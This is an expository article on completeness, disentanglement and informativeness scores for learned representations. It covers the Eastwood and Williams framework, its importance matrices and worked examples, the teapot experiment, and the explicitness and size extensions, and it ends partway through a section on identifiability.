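# Completeness and Disentanglement of Learned Concepts

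## Ground-truth concepts, extracted concepts and the one-to-one ideal

Completeness and disentanglement describe how well the internal variables that a machine-learning model computes from its data match the properties a person would use to describe the same data, such as the colour of an object or the tense of a sentence. The variables are disentangled to the degree that each one captures at most one such property. They are complete to the degree that each property is captured by a single variable. Eastwood and Williams (2018) defined both terms this way in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* and proposed a score for each. If a model met both conditions perfectly, one variable would contain all of its information about colour and no information about any other property.

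A neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of an image, into successive lists of numbers, each of which is a representation of the input. The choice of representation strongly affects what a learning method can do with the data. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) suggested that this is because the properties that explain the data can be easy to pick out in one representation and tangled together in another.

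*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) uses the example of images of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. The ground-truth concepts here are colour and shape, the properties that vary in the data and have known labels. Many papers call such concepts generative factors. The name comes from a two-step model of how data arise, described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020): some process draws a value for each factor, then produces the observation from those values. This is literally true of computer-drawn shapes, because a program picks "blue" and "square" and then paints the pixels. For photographs it is an assumption, and the factors are much less obvious. One definition, from Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013),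 is that factors are whatever one could change without changing the others.

An extracted concept is one variable of the learned representation that someone interprets as a concept. It is also called a code variable, a latent, a feature or, in some papers, a neuron. Suppose a network represents each coloured shape with four numbers, v1 to v4. Ideally, v1 has one value for blue and another for yellow, whatever the shape; v2 has one value for squares and another for circles, whatever the colour; and v3 and v4 never change.

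### Four ways for the mapping to fail

Splitting means that one ground-truth concept is spread over several extracted concepts. The network might have one variable that switches on for blue and another for yellow. Each is only about colour and could be labelled, but anyone who wants to read, change or delete colour has to find both. Sometimes the geometry of a concept makes splitting hard to avoid. Eastwood and Williams point out that the direction an object faces runs round a circle, which a single number on an ordinary line cannot capture accurately.

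Merging is the reverse, with one extracted concept standing for two ground-truth concepts. Mahon and colleagues describe a variable that is 0 for every blue square, 1 for every yellow circle, and 0 or 1 at random for blue circles and yellow squares. Reading 0 as "blue" and 1 as "yellow" gives the right colour for all the blue squares, all the yellow circles and half of the rest, which makes 75 per cent if the four kinds are equally common. Reading 0 as "square" and 1 as "circle" is also 75 per cent accurate, so neither "colour" nor "shape" is the right name for the variable. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving. A model that learns only from the correct actions can confuse pedestrians with red lights, because both mean that the car must stop. The confusion does no harm until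 someone uses the model where the difference matters, for instance in an emergency vehicle that may cross a red light.

A concept is omitted when no variable encodes it, and this can be deliberate. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) gives the example of face photographs, where a person's identity is irrelevant to recognising their expression. An engineer might therefore build features that ignore identity, but those features would be useless for recognising people. Bengio and colleagues call such features invariant and distinguish them from disentangled features, which separate information without discarding it. They advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because designers rarely know in advance which factors a later task will need.

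Finally, an extracted concept may match nothing on the list. It may be constant, vary with noise, or vary with something real that nobody labelled, such as the size of the shape. The labels for colour and shape aren't enough to tell the last two cases apart.

Splitting and merging can occur together without any loss of information. Suppose colour is −1 for blue and +1 for yellow, and shape is −1 for square and +1 for circle. Let v1 = colour + shape and v2 = colour − shape. Colour is then half the sum of v1 and v2, and shape is half their difference, so both can be recovered exactly. But no ordinary word describes v1, which is 2 for yellow circles, −2 for blue squares, and 0 for yellow squares and blue circles.

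### The ideal as a permutation matrix

A permutation matrix is a square table of numbers with a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a list by it puts the list in a different order and does nothing more. Eastwood and Williams state their ideal with a slightly looser object, the generalised permutation matrix, in which any non-zero number may stand in place of each 1. It reorders the list and rescales the entries. When the model has exactly as many variables as there are ground-truth concepts, such a matrix should connect the two. When it has more, the same pattern should appear with some unused variables left over, which Eastwood and Williams call "dead" units. For four variables and two concepts, the ideal could look like this:

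| Extracted concept | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 2 |
| v2 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 | −1 | 0 |
| v4 | 0 | 0 |

Here v1 is twice the shape value and v3 is the colour value with its sign flipped. Each of the four failures produces a different pattern in this kind of table. Splitting puts two or more non-zero entries in a single column, and merging puts them in a single row. Omission leaves a column empty. A variable that matches nothing has an empty row, as v2 and v4 do, which is compatible with the one-to-one ideal.

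Reordering and rescaling are harmless because a person only has to undo them once. So is any other reversible recoding of a single concept, such as swapping the codes for blue and yellow. The definition in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by requiring each learned concept to equal a single ground-truth concept up to an invertible transformation. They argue that this condition is useful in practice because a standard pairing algorithm (Hungarian matching) can then work out exactly which variable is which. When the condition fails, recovering the mapping can be arbitrarily difficult.

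Papers use the term "disentangled" inconsistently. Mahon and colleagues found that some definitions require only that each variable represent one factor, which allows a factor to be split across several variables, while most papers implicitly assume that each factor also has only one variable. Eastwood and Williams avoid this ambiguity by naming and scoring the two requirements separately.

### Probes, entropy and the kinds of model involved

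A probe is a small predictor that takes the representation as input and outputs one ground-truth concept. Eastwood and Williams train one for each concept. A probe's accuracy shows whether the information is present. If the probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, its weights also show where the information is. For the scrambled variables above, a linear probe recovers colour perfectly with equal weight on v1 and v2, and only the weights show that colour is split between them. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Partly for this reason, Eastwood and Williams also use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

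Entropy measures how widely something is spread. To calculate it for a colour probe, we turn the probe's weights into shares that add up to 1, multiply each share p by −log p, and add the results. With four variables, using base-4 logarithms keeps the entropy between 0 and 1. It is 0 if colour depends on one variable alone and 1 if it depends equally on all four. Shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.5, because each half contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Small shares add more than one might expect, so shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.68, although one variable clearly dominates.

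A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns without labels. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a few variables, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the image and z the variables. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder's distribution q for straying from a fixed reference p in which the variables are independent. The ordinary model has β = 1. The β-VAE, a variant that many disentanglement studies use, sets β higher, in the hope that this extra pressure will push separate factors into separate variables.

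A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions, usually through a simple linear layer. A model that sorts coloured shapes would first predict a colour and a shape, and its final layer would use only those two predictions. Designers assign a concept to each variable by training it on labels for that concept, but labels are expensive. Bortolotti and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that when a design does without labels, the learned concepts are anonymous and users have to work out afterwards which concept each variable represents.

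In interpretability research, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations of another model, which are the numbers inside one of its layers. It rewrites them as a longer list of features, then reconstructs the original activations from that list (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement*). It is trained to reconstruct them accurately from only a few non-zero features, commonly by penalising the sum of the features' absolute values. *Position* (2025) justifies this sparsity on the grounds that all the text on the internet may involve a great many concepts, but any one sentence involves very few. The resulting representation is typically overcomplete, with far more extracted concepts than ground-truth labels.

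### Where the ideal came from

The permutation matrix entered through signal processing. In blind separation, several sensors each record a different weighted sum of several unknown signals, and the task is to recover the signals from the recordings alone. The recordings are x = As, where s is the signals and A is the unknown mixing weights. A method learns a second matrix W and outputs Wx. Independent component analysis chooses W so that the outputs depend on one another as little as possible. Amari, Cichocki and Yang attribute this framework to Pierre Comon's 1994 work in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*. It cannot recover the order of the signals. It also cannot recover their loudness, because a signal twice as strong with half the mixing weight produces identical recordings. Separation is therefore perfect when the product P = WA is a generalised permutation matrix.

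Yang and Amari (1997), in *Adaptive On-Line Learning Algorithms for Blind Separation*, measured the distance from that goal with what they called the cross-talking error (the earlier paper with Cichocki has the same formula under the name "performance index"):

E = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |pₖⱼ| − 1).

Each row of P describes one output and each column one source. The first half takes the absolute values in each row, divides them by the largest, adds them up and subtracts 1, which gives 0 if the row has a single non-zero entry. The second half does the same for columns. If there are two sources and half of the second leaks into the first output, the rows of P are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first row and the second column each contribute 0.5, so E = 1. For the scrambled colour and shape variables, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and E = 4, the worst value possible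 with two sources.

Eastwood and Williams acknowledge the two halves of the error as forerunners of disentanglement and completeness. The error adds them into one number, so it cannot distinguish merging from splitting. It also requires as many outputs as sources, as well as P, which exists only because the mixing and unmixing are both linear. Yang and Amari could calculate P because they had mixed the five test signals themselves.

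Bengio and colleagues also worried about linearity. They saw that independent components resembled the factors they hoped deep networks would separate, but doubted that a linear formula could relate the factors behind real-world data to what a camera records. In an image, light sources, object shapes and materials interact, and a shadow can look like an edge where there is none. Mahon and colleagues trace the idea of a disentangled representation to Bengio's 2009 work. *Deep Learning of Representations* has the wording closest to the later scores: a simple transformation, for example a linear one, should be enough to predict the factors, and ideally it should use only a few elements of the representation, much like a probe with its weights concentrated in a few places.

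In 2018, Eastwood and Williams still called visual inspection "the standard evaluation metric". Researchers usually inspected latent traversals, in which they moved one variable of an image generator through its range, held the others fixed, and looked at what changed in the pictures. A variable passed if only one property, such as colour, changed. Researchers relied on inspection partly because image generators produce pictures anyway, whereas scoring against true factors requires labels for them. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) observes that the strict notion of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors. Researchers had also not agreed on what to score. Papers implied various requirements, and Eastwood and Williams complained that it was unclear what made one disentangled representation better than another.

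Some researchers measured disentanglement. *Deep Learning of Representations* describes a study of Amazon reviews in which some hidden units specialised in the type of product and others in whether the review was positive. The separation was imperfect, so the researchers calculated how sensitive units were to each factor. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues, who introduced the β-VAE, proposed a numerical disentanglement score, which Eastwood and Williams regarded as a partial remedy.

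Their own traversals show the limits of judging disentanglement by eye. They trained an ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and InfoGAN (an image generator of a different design) on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. In all three models, each traversal changed one kind of thing, and all three looked highly disentangled. With linear probes, however, InfoGAN scored 0.72 for completeness and the β-VAE 0.59.

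## Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness defined and measured

Eastwood and Williams use a four-step procedure that gives InfoGAN a completeness score of 0.72 and the β-VAE a score of 0.59. They first train a model on synthetic data with known ground-truth concepts. They then pass the images through the model and record the values of its variables, which they call the code. Next, they train one probe per concept on the code. Finally, they measure how far the probes' use of the variables departs from a one-to-one mapping and how large the probes' errors are.

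Only the probes use the concept labels, so the procedure works for models trained without them. But it needs the true value of every concept for every image, which is why Eastwood and Williams restrict it to synthetic data.

Even when the true concepts are known, no amount of data may be enough to determine which concepts a model should find. Suppose the data are a linear mixture of two concepts whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, as it is for two independent normal variables with equal variance. A rotated pair of concepts then explains the data exactly as well as the true pair. Eastwood and Williams accept that disentanglement and completeness are not valid in this case, because both would depend on an arbitrary rotation. Informativeness remains valid, since a rotation loses no information.

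### From probes to an importance matrix

With K ground-truth concepts and L extracted concepts, the importance matrix R has L rows and K columns. Each non-negative entry Rᵢⱼ measures how much extracted concept i contributes to predicting ground-truth concept j. Eastwood and Williams use two types of probe and compute R differently for each.

The lasso is a linear probe with a penalty on its weights. For concept j, with true value zⱼ and variables v₁ to v_L, training looks for the weights that minimise

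average of (zⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ)² + α Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|.

The penalty pushes weights that contribute little to exactly zero, and α controls its strength. Eastwood and Williams choose the α that gives the lowest error on a separate set of images. They use the absolute value of each weight as the importance, Rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ|. This makes sense only if the variables are on the same scale, because a variable that runs into the thousands can dominate a prediction even with a weight of 0.001. So before training the probe, they rescale every variable and every concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

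Each tree in a random forest passes a code through a series of splits, each of which tests whether one variable is above a threshold (for instance, whether v1 is above 0.3). The more of a tree's splits use a variable, the more important that variable is for the prediction. Eastwood and Williams use ten trees and again choose the main setting, here the depth of the trees, with validation images.

Locatello and colleagues instead use gradient boosted trees for this step, which are trained one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They also transpose R, so that concepts are its rows. A disentanglement formula written for the rows of the original R would calculate completeness if applied to their version.

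Unlike the earlier score that Higgins and colleagues proposed for the β-VAE, this procedure gives the whole matrix. For that score, they hold one concept fixed, draw pairs of images that differ at random in everything else, and average the absolute differences between the codes in each pair. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed concept from these averages. Eastwood and Williams call this "unnecessarily cumbersome" because it requires new sets of images and yields only one number. The score can also miss obvious failures. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of such metrics, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built codes in which every variable was an equal mixture of two concepts. The classifier still identified the fixed concept every time, from the pair of variables that had changed least, so the score was perfect.

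### The three scores

Disentanglement comes from the rows of R. Row i lists everything that the probes use extracted concept i for. To score a row, first divide each entry by the row's total,

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ,

and then subtract the entropy of these shares from 1:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

The plus sign is correct because the logarithm of a share is never positive. The logarithm has base K because a variable's importance can spread over K concepts. Dᵢ is therefore 1 if variable i matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

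The overall score is a weighted average,

D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ,

where the weight ρᵢ is the total of row i divided by the total of the whole matrix. The weights are there for unused variables. A probe seldom gives an unused variable an importance of exactly zero. Suppose three variables have perfect rows that add up to 2 in total, and a fourth has importances of 0.001 for colour and 0.001 for shape. Its shares are 0.5 and 0.5, so its own score is 0, and a plain average over the four variables would be 0.75. That would be a heavy penalty for a variable that does nothing. With the weights, D is 0.999.

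Completeness comes from the columns. Column j lists every variable that the probe for concept j draws on. The calculation is the same as before, but it divides each entry by the column's total and uses logarithms to base L, since there are L variables over which a concept can spread:

Qᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ.

Cⱼ is 1 if only one variable contributes and 0 if all L variables contribute equally. The overall score C is the unweighted average of Cⱼ over all concepts.

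Eastwood and Williams describe any concept that several variables share as overcomplete, and call it "maximally overcomplete" when its score is 0. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses "overcomplete" for a representation that has more variables than there are concepts. A representation with ten variables for five concepts is overcomplete in this second sense even if each concept has one variable to itself and the other five variables are unused. Because the two meanings are easy to confuse, "split" is the clearer word for a shared concept.

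The scale of the columns affects the disentanglement score. A random forest's importances for each concept add up to 1, but lasso weights need not. Suppose v1 is the only useful variable, with a lasso weight of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape. The raw weights give v1 a disentanglement of 0.53, since most of the weight in its row is for colour. If we first rescale each column to add up to 1, both entries become 1 and the disentanglement is 0. Rescaling makes the weak link to shape count as much as the link to colour, because v1 is the only variable that helps predict shape, however poorly. The 2018 paper uses the lasso weights without rescaling, while the later definition in *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) requires each column to sum to 1.

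Informativeness measures how well the probes predict. Eastwood and Williams define it for concept j as the average prediction error, so lower is better. In their experiment, this is the root-mean-square error with every concept scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the error is 0 for a perfect probe and 1 for a probe that always guesses the average value.

Most later papers reverse the scale so that 1 is best, but in different ways. Eastwood and colleagues subtract the expected loss from 1, using whatever loss suits the data. Joshi and colleagues suggest the share of a concept's variance that the probe explains. Carbonneau and colleagues subtract six times the mean squared error from 1, because two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6. If a concept is uniform between 0 and 1 and the probe's typical error is half the concept's standard deviation,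 informativeness is 0.5 as the 2018 paper calculates it, 0.75 as explained variance and 0.875 on Carbonneau and colleagues' scale. Informativeness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the error function is the same.

Disentanglement and completeness mean little without informativeness, because R records which variables the probes use, not how accurate their predictions are. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code of eight variables that was pure noise, unrelated to the eight concepts. With lasso probes, both scores still came out above 0.3, because the penalty had pushed some of the meaningless weights towards zero but not others, which looked like a partial one-to-one mapping. A concept that the model has lost entirely can also go unnoticed. Joshi and colleagues use a version of completeness that weights each concept by its column total. This makes no difference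 when every column sums to 1, but a concept that no variable encodes has a total of about zero and drops out of the average, so only informativeness falls.

The formulas for disentanglement and completeness have otherwise changed little. Mueller and colleagues apply them to features inside language models, and Joshi and colleagues list disentanglement as one of the three measures that researchers in their area report most often.

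### Three worked matrices

The table shows three possible importance matrices for colour and shape, each with four extracted concepts and with columns that sum to 1.

| Extracted concept | Split: colour | Split: shape | Merged: colour | Merged: shape | Mixed: colour | Mixed: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| v2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| v3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
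| v4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The split matrix could arise if v1 and v2 were two equally noisy readings of colour, so that the best prediction was their average. They contribute only to colour, and v3 contributes only to shape, so all three have a disentanglement of 1. Since v4 has no weight, D = 1. The colour shares of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.5 in base 4, so colour has a completeness of 0.5. Shape has a completeness of 1, so C = 0.75.

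In the merged matrix, v1 alone predicts both colour and shape, which is possible without losing any information. For example, v1 could be −3 for blue squares, −1 for blue circles, 1 for yellow squares and 3 for yellow circles. A decision tree can then predict the colour from whether v1 is above 0, and the shape with two more thresholds. Each concept depends on a single variable, so C = 1. But the row for v1 splits evenly between colour and shape, so its disentanglement is 0, and because v1 has all the weight, D = 0 too. Judged only on completeness and informativeness, this model would get a perfect score, although no single concept name fits v1.

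The mixed matrix is closer to what a real model produces. The row for v1 adds up to 0.9, so its shares are 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 for colour and 0.111 for shape. Their entropy in base 2 is 0.503, which leaves v1 with a disentanglement of 0.497. The other two variables in use, v2 and v3, each score 1. The whole matrix adds up to 2, so the weights are 0.45 for v1, 0.1 for v2 and 0.45 for v3, and

D = 0.45 × 0.497 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 ≈ 0.77.

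In the columns, colour has a base-4 entropy of 0.361 and a completeness of 0.639, while shape has an entropy of 0.235 and a completeness of 0.765. The average completeness is C ≈ 0.70.

If the 0.1 in the shape column moves from v1 to the unused v4, completeness stays at 0.70, since it depends only on the sizes of the shares in a column and not on which variables have them. Disentanglement rises from 0.77 to 1, because v1 is now used only for colour. The completeness score therefore doesn't distinguish a concept that is partly encoded in an otherwise unused variable from one that is partly encoded in another concept's variable.

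Completeness alone, then, does not give a one-to-one mapping. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the two scores are not symmetrical in this respect. If there are exactly as many variables as concepts and the model represents every concept, perfect disentanglement guarantees perfect completeness, because no variables are left over to split a concept across. Perfect completeness does not guarantee perfect disentanglement, because two concepts can share a variable while another variable captures none. When there are more variables than concepts, perfect disentanglement no longer guarantees perfect completeness, as the split matrix shows.

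### The effective number of variables

A completeness of 0.64 is hard to picture. Eastwood and colleagues describe the score as measuring the average number of variables that it takes to capture a concept, but it isn't a count, and it goes down as the number goes up. One line of algebra turns it into a count:

effective number of variables for concept j = L^(1−Cⱼ).

To see why, suppose n variables contribute equally to concept j, each with a share of 1/n. The entropy is then log_L n, so Cⱼ = 1 − log_L n, and raising L to the power 1 − Cⱼ gives n. When the shares are unequal, the result is the number of equally important variables that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same calculation to find the effective number of species in a habitat. This number is also the perplexity of the shares, which is better known as a measure of how well language models predict text.

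In the split matrix, colour has an effective number of 4^0.5 = 2 and shape has 1. In the mixed matrix, colour and shape each have two variables with non-zero importance, but their effective numbers are 1.65 and 1.38 because one variable has most of the importance. The effective number can be well above 1 even when one variable dominates. For example, importance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6.

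Counts are easier to compare than raw scores, since a completeness of 0.5 means two variables out of four but about three out of ten. When C is the overall score, L^(1−C) is the geometric mean of the effective numbers for the individual concepts, so it is never higher than their ordinary mean. If one concept depends on a single variable and another depends equally on all four, C is 0.5 and the formula gives 2, while the ordinary mean is 2.5.

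The same conversion works for rows, where K^(1−Dᵢ) is the effective number of concepts in variable i. In the mixed matrix, this number is 1.42 for v1.

An experiment by Carbonneau and colleagues provides a check on these numbers. They copied each of four concepts into two identical variables, so the correct effective number is 2, which gives a completeness of 0.67 with eight variables. Random forest probes gave 0.7. With two concepts in four copies each, the correct completeness is 0.33, and the forests gave 0.4. Lasso probes gave 1.0 both times, which is the correct score when there are no copies. The lasso's penalty is the same whether one of two identical variables has all the weight or both share it, so training doesn't favour sharing, and the probe put all the weight on one copy. The formula scored each matrix correctly, but the lasso's matrix showed only which variables one probe used,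 and the concepts were also available in others.

### The teapot experiment

Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on 200,000 computer-drawn colour images of a teapot, each 64 pixels square. Five concepts varied independently, each with a uniform distribution: the viewing direction (azimuth), the height of the viewpoint (elevation), and the amounts of red, green and blue in the teapot's colour. The teapot's shape and the lighting stayed the same, and there was no background.

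They compared four models with ten variables each, twice the number of concepts. The simple baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear method that finds the directions in which the images vary most. The others were an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE with β = 6, and InfoGAN, which trains an image generator so that another network can recover the code from the generated image. The table gives the average scores. "Error" is informativeness in its original form, so lower is better.

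| Model | Lasso: D | Lasso: C | Lasso: error | Forest: D | Forest: C | Forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

PCA came last on every measure, and InfoGAN had the highest disentanglement and completeness with both types of probe. The forest scores mean that a typical concept effectively took 3.0 variables in PCA, 1.8 in the VAE, 1.7 in the β-VAE and 1.3 in InfoGAN. The β-VAE's extra pressure towards independent variables helped little. On both disentanglement and completeness, the β-VAE scored slightly below the ordinary VAE with the lasso and slightly above it with the forest.

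With forest probes, InfoGAN's lead in average completeness comes from the two viewing angles. It scored 0.94 on elevation, against 0.67 for the β-VAE and 0.61 for the VAE, and it also did better on azimuth, which every model split over several variables. All three neural networks scored at least 0.90 on each of red, green and blue, which is at most 1.3 effective variables per colour, and the β-VAE was slightly ahead of InfoGAN on blue. Carbonneau and colleagues advise researchers to report the scores for each concept separately, because a single average cannot distinguish a model that is mediocre throughout from one that is good with a few problem cases, as the teapot networks clearly are.

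The weights in the disentanglement score also matter here. Eastwood and Williams identify three of InfoGAN's ten variables as dead or redundant. With forest probes, a plain average of the ten disentanglement scores would be 0.84 for InfoGAN, 0.85 for the VAE and 0.87 for the β-VAE, so InfoGAN would rank last. With the weighted average, it ranks first, narrowly ahead of the β-VAE.

The ranking is based on one set of scores for each model, and Eastwood and Williams give no spread across repeated training runs. Locatello and colleagues later found, in a much larger study, that random seeds and training settings seem to matter more than the choice of method, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models is no reason to prefer either. The comparison also depends partly on visual judgement, because Eastwood and Williams chose the settings for the β-VAE and InfoGAN by weighing image quality against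 how disentangled the traversals looked. PCA's deficit is too large for these problems to explain, and the same may well be true of InfoGAN's lead in completeness, which is 0.10 or more with either probe.

Eastwood and Williams also tested whether probes could still predict concepts from the codes when the concepts appeared in new combinations. Before training, they removed all images of distinctly red teapots seen from high up, about a tenth of the total. If a model keeps redness and elevation in separate variables, a probe that has learned each from other images should still work on a red teapot seen from above. With forest probes, the average error on the missing images rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the VAE and from 0.10 to 0.16 for the β-VAE. For InfoGAN it rose from 0.13 to 0.31, mostly because the error for red rose from 0.14 to 0.63. For PCA it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. The model with the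 most complete and most disentangled code, InfoGAN, therefore generalised less well to unfamiliar combinations than the two autoencoders. Eastwood and Williams treat this test as a "bonus" rather than part of the framework. It covers only one gap in one dataset, but it counts against assuming that a higher score will bring better generalisation.

The choice of probe changed the results more than the choice among the three networks did. Replacing the lasso with a forest raised the VAE's disentanglement from 0.67 to 0.86 and its completeness from 0.62 to 0.75. The VAE's error fell from 0.37, well above InfoGAN's, to 0.09, the lowest of all. The VAE had encoded the concepts accurately, but in curved relationships that a weighted sum could not fit, while InfoGAN's variables for elevation and the three colours were close to straight-line functions of the concepts. Eastwood and Williams regard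 the forest's error as the better measure of informativeness because it depends less on how simply the model has encoded the information.

Carbonneau and colleagues likewise judge the version with random forests to be the best all-round metric of those they reviewed. However, it took by far the most computing time and needs a good deal of data. Researchers also have to tune it carefully, because a forest that overfits makes disentanglement and completeness look worse than they are. A completeness score of 0.75 therefore describes a model together with a particular probe, and anyone who quotes it should name both.

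## Explicitness, size and the link to identifiability

The VAE's teapot results showed that a code can contain concepts that a weighted sum cannot fully extract. None of the three original scores measures how hard the extraction is. DCI-ES, Eastwood and colleagues' extension of the 2018 framework, adds two scores. Explicitness (E) measures the difficulty of extraction by how simple a predictor can be and still extract the concepts, and size (S) compares the number of concepts with the number of variables.

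They motivate explicitness with three artificial codes. The first is the true labels plus a little random noise. A linear probe does well on it, but no probe can remove the noise. The second is the raw pixels of the image. A linear probe does poorly on these, but a powerful enough network predicts the concepts better from pixels than from the noisy labels. The third mixes all the concepts evenly in every variable, like the scrambled colour and shape variables. A linear probe can unmix the concepts perfectly, but the code's disentanglement is 0.

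### The loss-capacity curve

To calculate explicitness, researchers train a series of probes for each concept, with capacities that increase from κ₁ to κ_T. Capacity is a measure of how complicated a function a probe can fit. For a random forest, it could be the maximum depth of the trees. Plotting each probe's loss (its average error on new images) against its capacity gives the loss-capacity curve. The area under the curve is

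A = Σₜ [½(ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) − ℓ_min] · (κₜ − κₜ₋₁).

Here ℓₜ is the loss of probe t, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that any of the probes achieves on this code. The sum runs from the second probe to the one that achieves ℓ_min. If the simplest probe already achieves it, A is 0. The explicitness of the code for one concept is

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where ℓ_base is the loss of a predictor that ignores the code and always guesses the average, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible, usually 0. The denominator is the area of a triangle, the one under a straight line that falls from ℓ_base at the lowest capacity to ℓ_best at the highest. E is therefore 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other and 0 if the loss falls steadily along that line. It approaches −1 if the loss stays at the baseline until the most powerful probe. The overall score is the average over concepts.

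Suppose the capacities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. On one code, the five probes have losses of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70, the triangle's area is 2, and E = 0.65. On a worse code, the losses are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The first two probes do as well as before, and the three more powerful ones do much worse. But the area is measured above the lowest loss on the curve, which is now 0.3, so the area is only 0.15 and E rises to 0.93.

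The score goes up because A measures the distance to the code's own lowest loss. In the extreme case, a constant code has an explicitness of 1, because no probe can do better than guessing and the simplest probe guesses as well as any other. E measures how easily a predictor can extract the information in a code, while only informativeness measures how much information there is.

Other researchers had already argued that a probe's accuracy is not enough. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposed comparing representations by the best available trade-offs between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, summarised as an area or volume. This requires an upper limit on complexity, much as explicitness requires a κ_T. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plotted loss against the amount of training data instead of capacity. One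 of its measures is the number of examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss. Another, surplus description length, adds up how far the probe's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor as the probe learns. The best possible loss may be unknown, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) replaces it with the trained predictor's test loss. Explicitness also uses an achieved loss for this purpose, and the example with the two codes shows the drawback.

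### Size

Size is S = K/L, the number of ground-truth concepts divided by the number of variables. It is 1 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as the representation becomes more overcomplete.

Eastwood and colleagues added the size score because large representations have an advantage on the other scores. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) on images with seven concepts. Increasing the number of variables from 10 to 500 raised informativeness from 0.99 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93. Most of the gain in explicitness came from the linear probe, the simplest one, which has 50 times as many weights with 500 variables as with 10. An autoencoder with only 5 variables lost a good deal of information, with an informativeness of 0.75, but its explicitness was 0.74, slightly higher than that of the 10-variable model. This looks like the effect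 in the example, where losing information raises explicitness.

### What perfect scores prove

Identifiability theory studies when a learning method must recover the true factors. Exact recovery is too much to expect, so each theorem specifies which differences from the true factors are acceptable. Eastwood and colleagues connect their scores to two standard versions of identifiability. In both, K = L, and all concepts and variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

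- A code identifies the concepts *up to sign and order* if v = Pz, where P is a permutation matrix in which some of the 1s may be −1. Each variable is then a copy of one concept, possibly with its sign flipped.
- A code identifies the concepts *up to order and one-variable reparametrisation* if each variable is an invertible function of one concept, vᵢ = hᵢ(zⱼ), with a different concept for each variable. A variable that equals the cube of an object's size would qualify.

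The link between identifiability and the scores starts from the importance matrix R, with each column scaled to sum to 1. If D = C = 1 and K = L, then R is a permutation matrix. Since C is an average of scores that cannot exceed 1, every concept has a completeness of 1, and so every column has an entropy of 0. Each column therefore contains a single 1 and is 0 elsewhere. D is also an average of scores that cannot exceed 1, so every row with any weight has only one non-zero entry, and no two columns have their 1s in the same row. Since there are as many rows as columns, every row contains exactly one 1.

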